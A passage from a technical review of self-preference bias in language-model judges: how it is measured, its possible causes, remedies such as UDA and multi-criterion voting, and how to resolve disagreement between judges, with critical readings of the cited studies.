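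When the opponent was Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. But a weak model can also get a high DBG score by guessing. If a model deserves to win 8% of comparisons but picks winners at random, it will choose its own answer in 50% of them, for a DBG score of 42 points. Guessing could explain much of the smallest Qwen model's score.

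### Answers of equal quality

Guessing does less harm if the judge compares only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. They treated two answers to the same prompt as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders.

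The Probabilistic Inclination Ratio (PIR) is the share of pairs containing the judge's own answer in which the judge chose that answer both times. For the baseline, Null-PIR, the researchers took equal pairs of answers from other models, designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge chose the designated answer both times. Self-preference is PIR minus Null-PIR. The table shows six of the 20 models.

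| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

On this measure, eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers, so self-preference is not universal among judges.

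Leniency cannot affect these results, because every verdict is a choice between two answers. Null-PIR also accounts for inconsistency. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of −0.001, but its PIR and Null-PIR were both 0.007, so it almost never made the same choice in both answer orders. Its near-zero self-preference is therefore a sign of unreliability rather than fairness.

Subtracting Null-PIR cannot completely remove the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues also claim that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so Null-PIR is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that always chose the longer answer, and always wrote the longest one, would have a PIR of 1 and a Null-PIR of 0.5. Its score of +0.5 would be self-preference in the sense used here,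 because it overrates its own answers, but the cause would be their length.

The method also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini, the two models that decide which answers are equal. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to tell apart, human experts agreed with the method about whether two answers were equal for 79.8% of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a model's answers, a model that judges its own answers accurately will seem biased against itself. The paper's breakdown by task is not usable because its tables conflict. For example, they list one Qwen3 model's self-preference on text generation as both 0.86 and 0.336.

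### Other judges as the reference

Researchers can also compare a judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, did this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent raises a player's rating by more. They calculated the percentage difference between the rating a model earns from its own verdicts and the average rating it earns from the other judges. A positive figure means that the model rated itself higher than the other judges did. On Arena-Hard, the figures ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On the researchers' own set of 100 prompts, the range was narrower, from −21% to +56%. The comparison uses no gold labels. The percentages also depend on the Elo scale's arbitrary zero point, so the same gap in ratings could produce a different percentage on another scale.

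For numerical scores, the equivalent of the double subtraction is to have every model grade every model. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) did this with eleven models that hold conversations about images. It calculated

residual = score − model's average − judge's average + overall average.

The model's average represents the quality of its answers, and the judge's average represents its leniency. All eleven models had positive residuals for their own conversations, averaging 2.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study, had the largest, at 12.9 points.

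Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, used a similar method on a much larger scale. Twelve models that read images each wrote captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all twelve models' captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers first standardised each judge's average scores, so that all judges had the same mean and spread. They then standardised the twelve judges' scores for each caption-writing model. A model's philautia score, from the Greek for self-love, is the score it gives itself after both steps.

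All twelve philautia scores, which are measured in standard deviations, were positive. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, at 3.02 with reference captions, near the maximum of about 3.2 for twelve judges. InternVL therefore rated its own captions far above the other judges' ratings, relative to the spread in ratings. If the other judges agree closely, a small excess in points can produce a large philautia score, so the measure is better for detecting self-preference than for estimating how much it inflates a grade.

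### Three measures of the same medical judges

Different measures can give opposite impressions of one judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 and ranked them, without knowing who wrote them. The researchers calculated three figures for each judge:

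- Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that the other seven judges give its answer, minus the rank it gives that answer itself.
- Answer Score Bias is the judge's score for its own answer minus the other judges' average score for it.
- Own-Answer Win Rate is how often the judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
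|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it is a strict grader and marked other models' answers down even more. Answer Score Bias does not separate self-preference from leniency or strictness. Own-Answer Win Rate is unaffected by leniency but does not account for answer quality, so Qwen3.8 27B seems to show little self-preference only because its answers were the weakest.

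Answer Rank Bias handles both problems better. Every judge had a positive value, and the average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Averages by specialty ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but differences that large could easily be due to chance. In a second test, where the models acted as doctors in conversations with simulated patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

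A judge cannot rank its own answers higher than first, which limits how large its Answer Rank Bias can be. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself first almost every time, and its figures imply that the other judges gave it an average rank of about 2.0. It could therefore have gained only about one place, and it gained 0.97. Its smaller Answer Rank Bias is not evidence that it is fairer than the GPT-5.6 judges, whose answers could have gained more places.

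The other judges' rankings, which serve as the reference, are also biased. When a judge moves its own answer up, the other seven answers move down by the same number of places in total. If self-preference were the judges' only bias, this would inflate the average Answer Rank Bias by one seventh, and the true average would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22. Some judges may also have been right to rank their own answers higher than the others did, but Ansari and colleagues have not finished the comparison with doctors' ratings that would help check this.

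### Justified and unjustified self-preference

Researchers can use questions with checkable answers to measure how often a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. To measure whether a preference was justified, they counted only pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

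Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, and the answers they preferred were usually correct. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in one of these pairs, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the best Llama model. On the other two tasks, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right in 81% to 89% of such cases.

In pairs where its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred that answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models preferred their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did in mathematics and general knowledge, but this trend was weaker in programming.

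Both findings can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and prefers its own answer in 940 of those. In the other 40, it prefers its own wrong answer 34 times. When it prefers its own answer, it is right in 940 of 974 cases, or 96.5%, but it fails to recognise 85% of its own mistakes. An operator who looked only at the first figure would trust the judge too much on the hardest questions.

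### How much of the bias is ordinary error?

A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies mistook much of this uncertainty for self-preference. They repeated four earlier experiments with an extra control. Where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge again. With s for the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer, self-preference is

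s(own answer) − s(other model's answer),

averaged over questions. The better answer in the pair stays the same.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
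| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. Their control left about half of the earlier results without statistical significance. It also changed which judges looked most biased. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B went from one of the least biased judges to the most biased.

The 89.6% figure does not apply to every judge. It appears to be a simple average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge favored other models' wrong answers over its own. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still had significant self-preference, and almost a third of Qwen2.5-72B's remained. On MATH-500, the same model still had an excess of 20 points, but that result is based on only 20 wrong answers. On open-ended tasks, the results depend on other models' judgments of which answers were inferior.

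*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this dispute and suggests that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems. That is a fair reading of experiments with older models, but guessing cannot explain all the newer results. A judge that ranked eight medical answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Terra at about 3.7, so guessing would make Terra look biased against itself. But Terra ranked itself at about 1.4.

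### Self-preference on rubrics

Another way to allow for a judge's general errors is to compare its error rates as a ratio. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. For criteria that an answer had failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided this false-positive rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that is equally lenient to both gets a ratio of 1.

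The table shows six of the twelve judges. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas", LiveCodeBench tests computer programs, and HealthBench grades medical conversations. Software can check answers on the first two, but the reference grades for HealthBench came from a majority vote of five models.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
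| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is probably high because the denominator is small. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts there, so it probably passed very few of other models' failures. False-positive rates of 2% and 0.1% give the same ratio as 20% and 1%, so a judge can have a high ratio even if it rarely passes its own failures. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so its difference from 1 could be due to chance.

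Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty. But a judge that misunderstood a task when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when grading that program. To distinguish this from a preference for its own work, researchers would need something like Roytburg and colleagues' control, using other models' programs that fail the same tests.

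### Effects on rankings

Self-preference can change a ranking, unlike uniform leniency, because it raises only one model's score. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a rival's answers have a gold score of 7.7 and the judge's own have 7.6. The judge adds 0.2 to the rival's score and 0.4 to its own, so it ranks itself first, 8.0 to 7.9.

Self-preference matters most when models have similar scores. On HealthBench, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. Either difference could change the order of leading models. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade nine models on scientific requests from real users. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Judges can disagree about first place for many reasons, and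 Brueckner and colleagues treat the top ranking as unresolved. When results are this close, a small self-preference in one judge could change which model ranks first.

Conflicting rankings can be evidence of bias. In a pilot for *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models by how funny they are, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged jokes by the same nine models. Each ranked itself first and chose its own joke in 87.5% of the 40 comparisons that included one. They cannot both be the funniest, so at least one ranking was wrong. The pilot used only five headlines. The project dropped both models as judges.

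In the medical results, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them 4.7. A hospital that used Sol as its only judge to choose between these models would therefore get a much more favourable view of Sol than the other judges would give. Claude Opus 5 also favoured itself, but the panel as a whole ranked it first by a wide margin, so its self-preference would not have changed the winner.

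A judge that underrates itself also distorts rankings. When two answers were equal in quality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in both presentation orders only 19% of the time, so it would probably rank itself too low among similar models.

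## Why do judges prefer answers like their own, and what reduces it?

Roytburg and colleagues found that ordinary error accounts for part of the self-preference that early studies measured. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the rest. A judge may recognise its own text, favour text it finds predictable, favour its own style, or favour answers from models trained on the same data.

These explanations overlap, because training data shape a model's style, and a consistent style makes text both recognisable and predictable. But they lead to different predictions about how a judge will treat a close relative's answers. It should favour them if it prefers familiar text, but treat them fairly if it favours only text it recognises as its own.

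### Recognising its own text

The main evidence for recognition as an explanation comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. Each judge saw two summaries, one of them its own, and was asked to choose the better one in one test and its own in another. Without any training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly in proportion to recognition accuracy.

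The paper acknowledges that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Both tests ask the judge to pick one of two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own in one test might do the same in the other. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels. These versions followed the same trend, so it is not just a side effect of recognition training. Another property, such as how confidently a model chooses, could still influence both scores. The Llama 2 results are weak evidence because that model reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries changed places.

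A more direct test added labels naming the source of each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the summary labelled as their own even when the label was false. On the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference. Operators should keep model names out of the judge's prompt, as most evaluations already do. Because ordinary grading usually has no such labels, the experiment does not show that judges recognise their own unlabelled text there.

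Later work partly supports the recognition explanation. Pombal and colleagues also found a link between self-preference and a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they graded answers separately, perhaps because judges can identify their own answer more easily in a side-by-side comparison.

However, recognition does not explain why some judges underrate their own answers. In the experiment by Yang, Hu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a capable judge, picking the better answer in 84 of 100 clearly unequal pairs, but it still favoured other models' answers over its own when the two were equally good.

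### Favouring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability by perplexity. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) · Σ log p_t],

where p_t is the probability that the judge gives to token t after the prompt and the preceding tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of one eighth, it is 8. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing tokens it considers probable.

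Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a user's vote. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers, then compared each judge's choices with the users' votes in each group. Most of the six open models they tested preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the users did.

For four of the six judges, the preference at a given difference in perplexity was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. This suggests that these judges favoured their own answers because those answers were predictable.

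Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether predictability explains GPT-4's self-preference, the strongest among the eight judges they measured, because they could not obtain its perplexities. The explanation also fits one of the open judges badly. OASST-Pythia-12B favoured predictable text more than people did but underrated its own answers.

More recent evidence suggests that perplexity is only one of several influences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied why judges favour answers in some languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. The study did not measure self-preference, so it does not refute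 the 2024 explanation, but it makes perplexity less likely to be the whole cause.

### Style and training data

To test the effect of style, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The table shows each judge's DBG score, which is the difference between the win rate the judge gives its own answers and the win rate those answers get in the gold verdicts.

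| Judge | Rewritten style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Only the smallest Llama model's score fell by clearly more than chance would produce with 500 prompts, and style may not be the cause. When a strong model rewrites the two answers, it can also make them more equal in quality. Suppose a judge guesses, and so picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win 30% of comparisons before rewriting and 42% afterwards, its DBG score would fall from 20 points to 8 without any change in its behaviour.

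The evidence on shared training data has the same weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. When compared with each other, the two models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, while the developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. (The paper also gives 10.5 and 2.1 for the chat versions, but those figures probably belong to the base models.) Training on the same data may have reduced the bias, or it may have made the answers more alike in quality. The drops are also small enough to be due to chance.

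Self-preference does not seem to begin with this later stage of training. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points and the chat version had 0.2, though guessing could again explain much of the base model's score. Each version's attention, meaning how strongly its calculations draw on each part of the input, was also higher for its own answers than the other version's attention to those same answers. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention would change the verdict.

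### Related models and models with similar errors

A judge can also favour models related to it. Pombal and colleagues found that judges tended to be more lenient towards failures by related models than by unrelated ones, even on criteria that software can check. In some cases, a judge was more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer came from itself or its model family.

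Koyama and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their image-captioning experiment. Four of the twelve models were built on Qwen language models, so there were twelve pairings in which one Qwen-based model judged another. In nine of them, the judge favoured the other model after adjustment for caption quality and the judge's leniency. Nine or more would happen about 7% of the time if the direction were random. Among all possible groups of four models, only one other count was higher, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

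LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations, about as much as it favoured itself (1.26). LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data from LLaVA-1.5, as well as the component that connects images to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. Shared data could explain the preference, but the experiment did not test this by varying the data.

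*Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases in which the judge is related to the model that wrote another model's training data. The problem is hard to avoid because many developers train on text from a few leading models and do not always disclose it. Koyama and colleagues found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, but could not determine the cause because the training data are not public.

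*Great Models Think Alike* (2025) is about judges that favour models whose errors resemble their own. This can happen even when the judge has no preference for a style. Suppose a judge marks 100 questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 20 of its own answers are wrong. Models A and B also get 20 wrong each, but A gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15 questions and B on five. The judge therefore gives A a higher score, although the two models are equally accurate.

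| Model | Both right | Same wrong answer | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 65 | 5 | 70 | 80 |

Suppose a judge scores model A 20 points above model B, although the two are equally accurate, because it accepts mistakes that it shares with A. Rewriting the answers in a common style would not help, because the judge would still accept those mistakes. Giving the judge a correct answer key would remove the bias.

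### What this means for retrained judges

Retraining a judge on a model's outputs could make it favour that model, but none of the experiments described so far tests this directly. A direct test would compare the judge's errors on that model's answers with its errors on other models' answers, before and after retraining. Singh and colleagues' retraining experiment could not reveal this bias, because both answers in each test pair came from the same model.

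The effect probably depends on what the judge learns from the outputs. Training it to write similar answers would make those answers more predictable to it, so it would favour them more if Wataoka and colleagues are right. Training it to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones gives it less reason to favour the model, because the good and bad answers share the same style.

In Cooper, the policy writes the correct answers in the reward model's training pairs and an assistant model writes the incorrect ones, so the reward model could also learn to prefer the policy's wording to the assistant's. The assistant was a copy of the policy's starting model, which probably limited the difference in wording.

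Labels from a model related to the policy carry a different risk. If the model that supplies the labels (the teacher) favours the policy, a judge trained to reproduce them will learn the same preference. The nearest evidence that judges learn their teacher's faults is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which policies trained against judges trained to copy the teacher's reasoning also fooled the teacher. But those faults were weaknesses that a policy could exploit, not a preference for related models.

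An operator can check for a new bias with the double subtraction from the previous section. Suppose the old judge overrated both the policy and a group of unrelated models by 0.2 points compared with gold labels. If the retrained judge overrates the policy by 0.6 points and the others by 0.3, retraining has introduced a bias of 0.3 points towards the policy.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
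|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in a common style | DBG scores fell by 0.8 to 11.5 points in the four examples above | An extra model call for each answer |
| Reference answers | Self-preference fell for four image-captioning judges and rose for four others | Writing the references |
| Judge from another family | Prevents self-preference, but effect on preference for similar models unknown | A suitable judge may be weaker |
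| UDA | The gap between a judge's rating of itself and other judges' ratings narrowed from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4% | 450,000 comparisons for training |
| Separate choices on five criteria | Average self-preference fell by 31.5% for four judges | Longer judgments |

The studies used different measures, so the sizes of these effects are not comparable.

Rewriting can remove information that the judge needs. If users care about clarity or tone, putting answers in a common style hides differences in quality. The rewriting model may also correct mistakes or add new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues used numerical representations of the texts to check that the meaning of one model's answers stayed similar, but this kind of check can miss a single changed number.

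Reference answers had mixed effects in Koyama and colleagues' experiment. Human-written captions lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. Gemini may not have become more biased, because the score can also rise when a reference makes the other judges agree more closely. References are more clearly useful on questions with one right answer. On open-ended tasks, a judge may mark down a good answer because it differs from the reference.

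A judge from another family cannot favour its own answers, because it has none in the comparison. It may still strongly favour or disfavour particular models. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL the lowest adjusted score in the whole captioning experiment. When an operator compares several models, every strong judge may also be related to at least one of them. A panel of judges, discussed in the next section, can reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences.

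Wataoka and colleagues suggest that panels give a judge's verdict less weight when the answer is highly predictable to that judge, but they did not test this. The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, and it would also reduce the weight of correct verdicts on answers that are predictable because they are right.

### How UDA adjusts a judge's ratings

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), from Zhang and colleagues, corrects a judge's ratings without human labels. It changes the usual way of calculating Elo ratings. When a judge compares answers from models i and j, the ordinary method updates model i's rating R_i by

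R_i ← R_i + K(r − p), with p = σ(R_i − R_j).

Here r is 1 if the judge prefers i's answer and 0 if it prefers j's, and p is the probability, based on the current ratings, that i would win. K, fixed at 32, controls how much one comparison changes the ratings.

UDA replaces the fixed K and the all-or-nothing result r:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. Software converts this answer and the two competing answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
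3. The software calculates how much the competing answers differ from each other and how close each one is to the judge's own.
4. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose a value of K for this comparison and a result between 0 and 1 for each model.
5. The ratings change as before, but with the new K and the new results.

For example, suppose two models have equal ratings, so p is 0.5, and the judge prefers the answer that resembles its own. The ordinary method adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points to the winner's rating. If the network sets K to 10 and the result to 0.6, the winner gains only 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 point.

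Zhang and colleagues first calculated ordinary Elo ratings from each of ten judges' verdicts and averaged the ratings across judges. They then trained the network to bring each judge's corrected ratings closer to this average. Training took eight hours on one graphics card, not counting the collection of the judges' verdicts.

The trained network was tested on 100 new prompts with human preference labels. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812, and the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63%. The test used only ten models, so each correlation is uncertain.

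The uncorrected average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than UDA's. An operator who already has verdicts from all ten judges would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for an operator who can run a panel once to train the network and then wants to use a single judge.

Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the corrected ratings agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, which is worse than with no correction. UDA can also preserve a bias that most of the judges share, because its target average contains the same bias.

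The method can also remove valid judgments. A judge's own answer may be the best one, but the network detects how similar the texts are, not which is correct, so it may reduce a deserved win in the same way as an undeserved one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pulling every judge towards the average can make good judges such as GPT-4o less accurate.

It is also unclear how much the corrected ratings depend on the judge's verdicts. In the published steps, the network does not take the verdict as input, and its results replace the verdict. If the software works as described, the network may be predicting the panel's average from the texts instead of correcting the judge's verdicts.

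### Changing the judge's task

Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt. Their judge picks the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer picked on at least three wins. The idea is that a familiar style may influence an overall impression more easily than five specific choices. The judge sees each pair in both orders, as in the original test.

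The 31.5% average reduction comes largely from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. This implies an average reduction of only about 10% to 19% for the other three judges, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. They tested only judges with a strong bias towards their own answers, so the method may not help judges that underrate their own. It is also unclear which baseline the reduction is measured against, because the paper describes the original method as scoring each answer separately, but the starting figures match those from its pairwise test.

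According to the paper, the judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers, although its main results include no figures for this. The majority vote could still cause mistakes on closer pairs. An answer with a dangerous factual error might lose on accuracy and depth but win on relevance, logic and clarity. The method would then choose it by three votes to two, even if the judge would have rejected it overall. Giving accuracy more weight, or a veto, would avoid this mistake.

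Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing is simpler, but it did not reliably reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes led to a slight increase, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when judges used more reasoning.

Grading each answer separately may be better when an operator does not need a direct comparison. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with separate scores or checklists than with pairwise comparison. Judging all the criteria together produced slightly less self-preference than judging them one at a time. This is some evidence that breaking a judgment into smaller parts does not always make it fairer, though the tasks differed from those Yang, Hu and colleagues used.

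Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by removing criteria on which judges often disagreed. This requires verdicts from several judges, and it can make a benchmark less useful. In their medical tests, criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Dropping the first two might reduce bias, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a model sends patients to hospital when they need it.

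## What should be done when judges disagree?

Judges can give very different scores to the same answers. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke each reference answer into short assertions, and three judges separately decided whether a system's answer stated each one. The judge Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the assertions, while GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The benchmark uses the majority verdict.

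Most of this disagreement was about strictness. If two judges rank answers in the same order but set different pass marks, the share of answers they disagree on equals the difference between their pass rates. Claude's and Gemini's pass rates differed by 21.8 points, and the two disagreed on about 22% of assertions, so Gemini almost never passed an assertion that Claude failed. The other two pairs nearly fit this pattern.

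A majority vote among such judges nearly always returns the verdict of the middle judge, here GPT-5.4. The reported rates of disagreement imply that the other two judges outvoted it on fewer than 2% of assertions. Shaik and colleagues argue for keeping all three judges because any two would tie on 11% to 22% of assertions. But GPT-5.4 alone would have given nearly the same results with a third of the judge calls. Repeating the grading hardly changed the scores, so the majority verdict is stable, but only gold labels could show whether GPT-5.4 applies the right standard.

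### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different strictness | One judge passes nearly everything that another passes, and more | Set a standard with gold labels, then adjust prompts or pass marks |
| Error by a judge | A checkable answer or an expert contradicts the judge | Give the judge less weight, replace it or ask a person |
| Ambiguous question or criterion | The judges' reasons show different readings | Rewrite it and grade again |
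| Legitimate human disagreement | Well-informed people also split | Report the split |

When judges disagree because some are stricter than others, someone has to decide how complete an answer must be to pass, and voting cannot settle that. Experts can label a sample of the disputed cases, and the operator can then add the experts' standard to every judge's prompt.

When judges disagree because a question is ambiguous, the question should be rewritten. One assertion in the Office benchmark read "States downloads should be blocked", without specifying which downloads. The experts changed it to cover sensitive documents on devices that do not meet security requirements. Another assertion combined two claims about storing carbon dioxide, so it was unclear how to grade an answer that made only one of them. The experts split it in two. Shaik and colleagues used a model to flag such problems, but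 an expert decided what to change, and most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

A poor criterion can also lead judges to agree with one another but contradict the gold label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that another kind of judge had confidently got wrong. Three language-model judges made the same error in 218 of their 252 verdicts on these cases, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly supports one answer and the human label gives another. If so, the criterion or the label needs correcting.

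Legitimate disagreement among people is hardest to see when a dataset keeps only one gold label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses ChaosNLI, which keeps 100 people's labels for each item. If 60 people chose the first label, 30 the second and 10 the third, scoring against the majority label would count a judge that picks the second as just as wrong as one that picks the third, even though three times as many people chose the second.

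### Majority vote and weighted votes

Majority voting works best when judges are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three judges reach 78% by majority vote and nine reach 90%. Condorcet described this effect in 1785.

The make-up of the panel matters most when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges checked computer programs. When the vote was close, the panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs and accepted 53.6% of incorrect ones, compared with 7.5% and 39.1% otherwise. The panel had more strict, inaccurate judges than lenient ones, which may explain why it rejected so many correct programs in close votes. An operator can check for such an imbalance by measuring each judge's error rates on a labelled sample.

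More accurate judges should have more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if errors are independent and the order of the options doesn't affect the verdicts, the best weight for a judge with accuracy a is

w = log[(K − 1)·a/(1 − a)],

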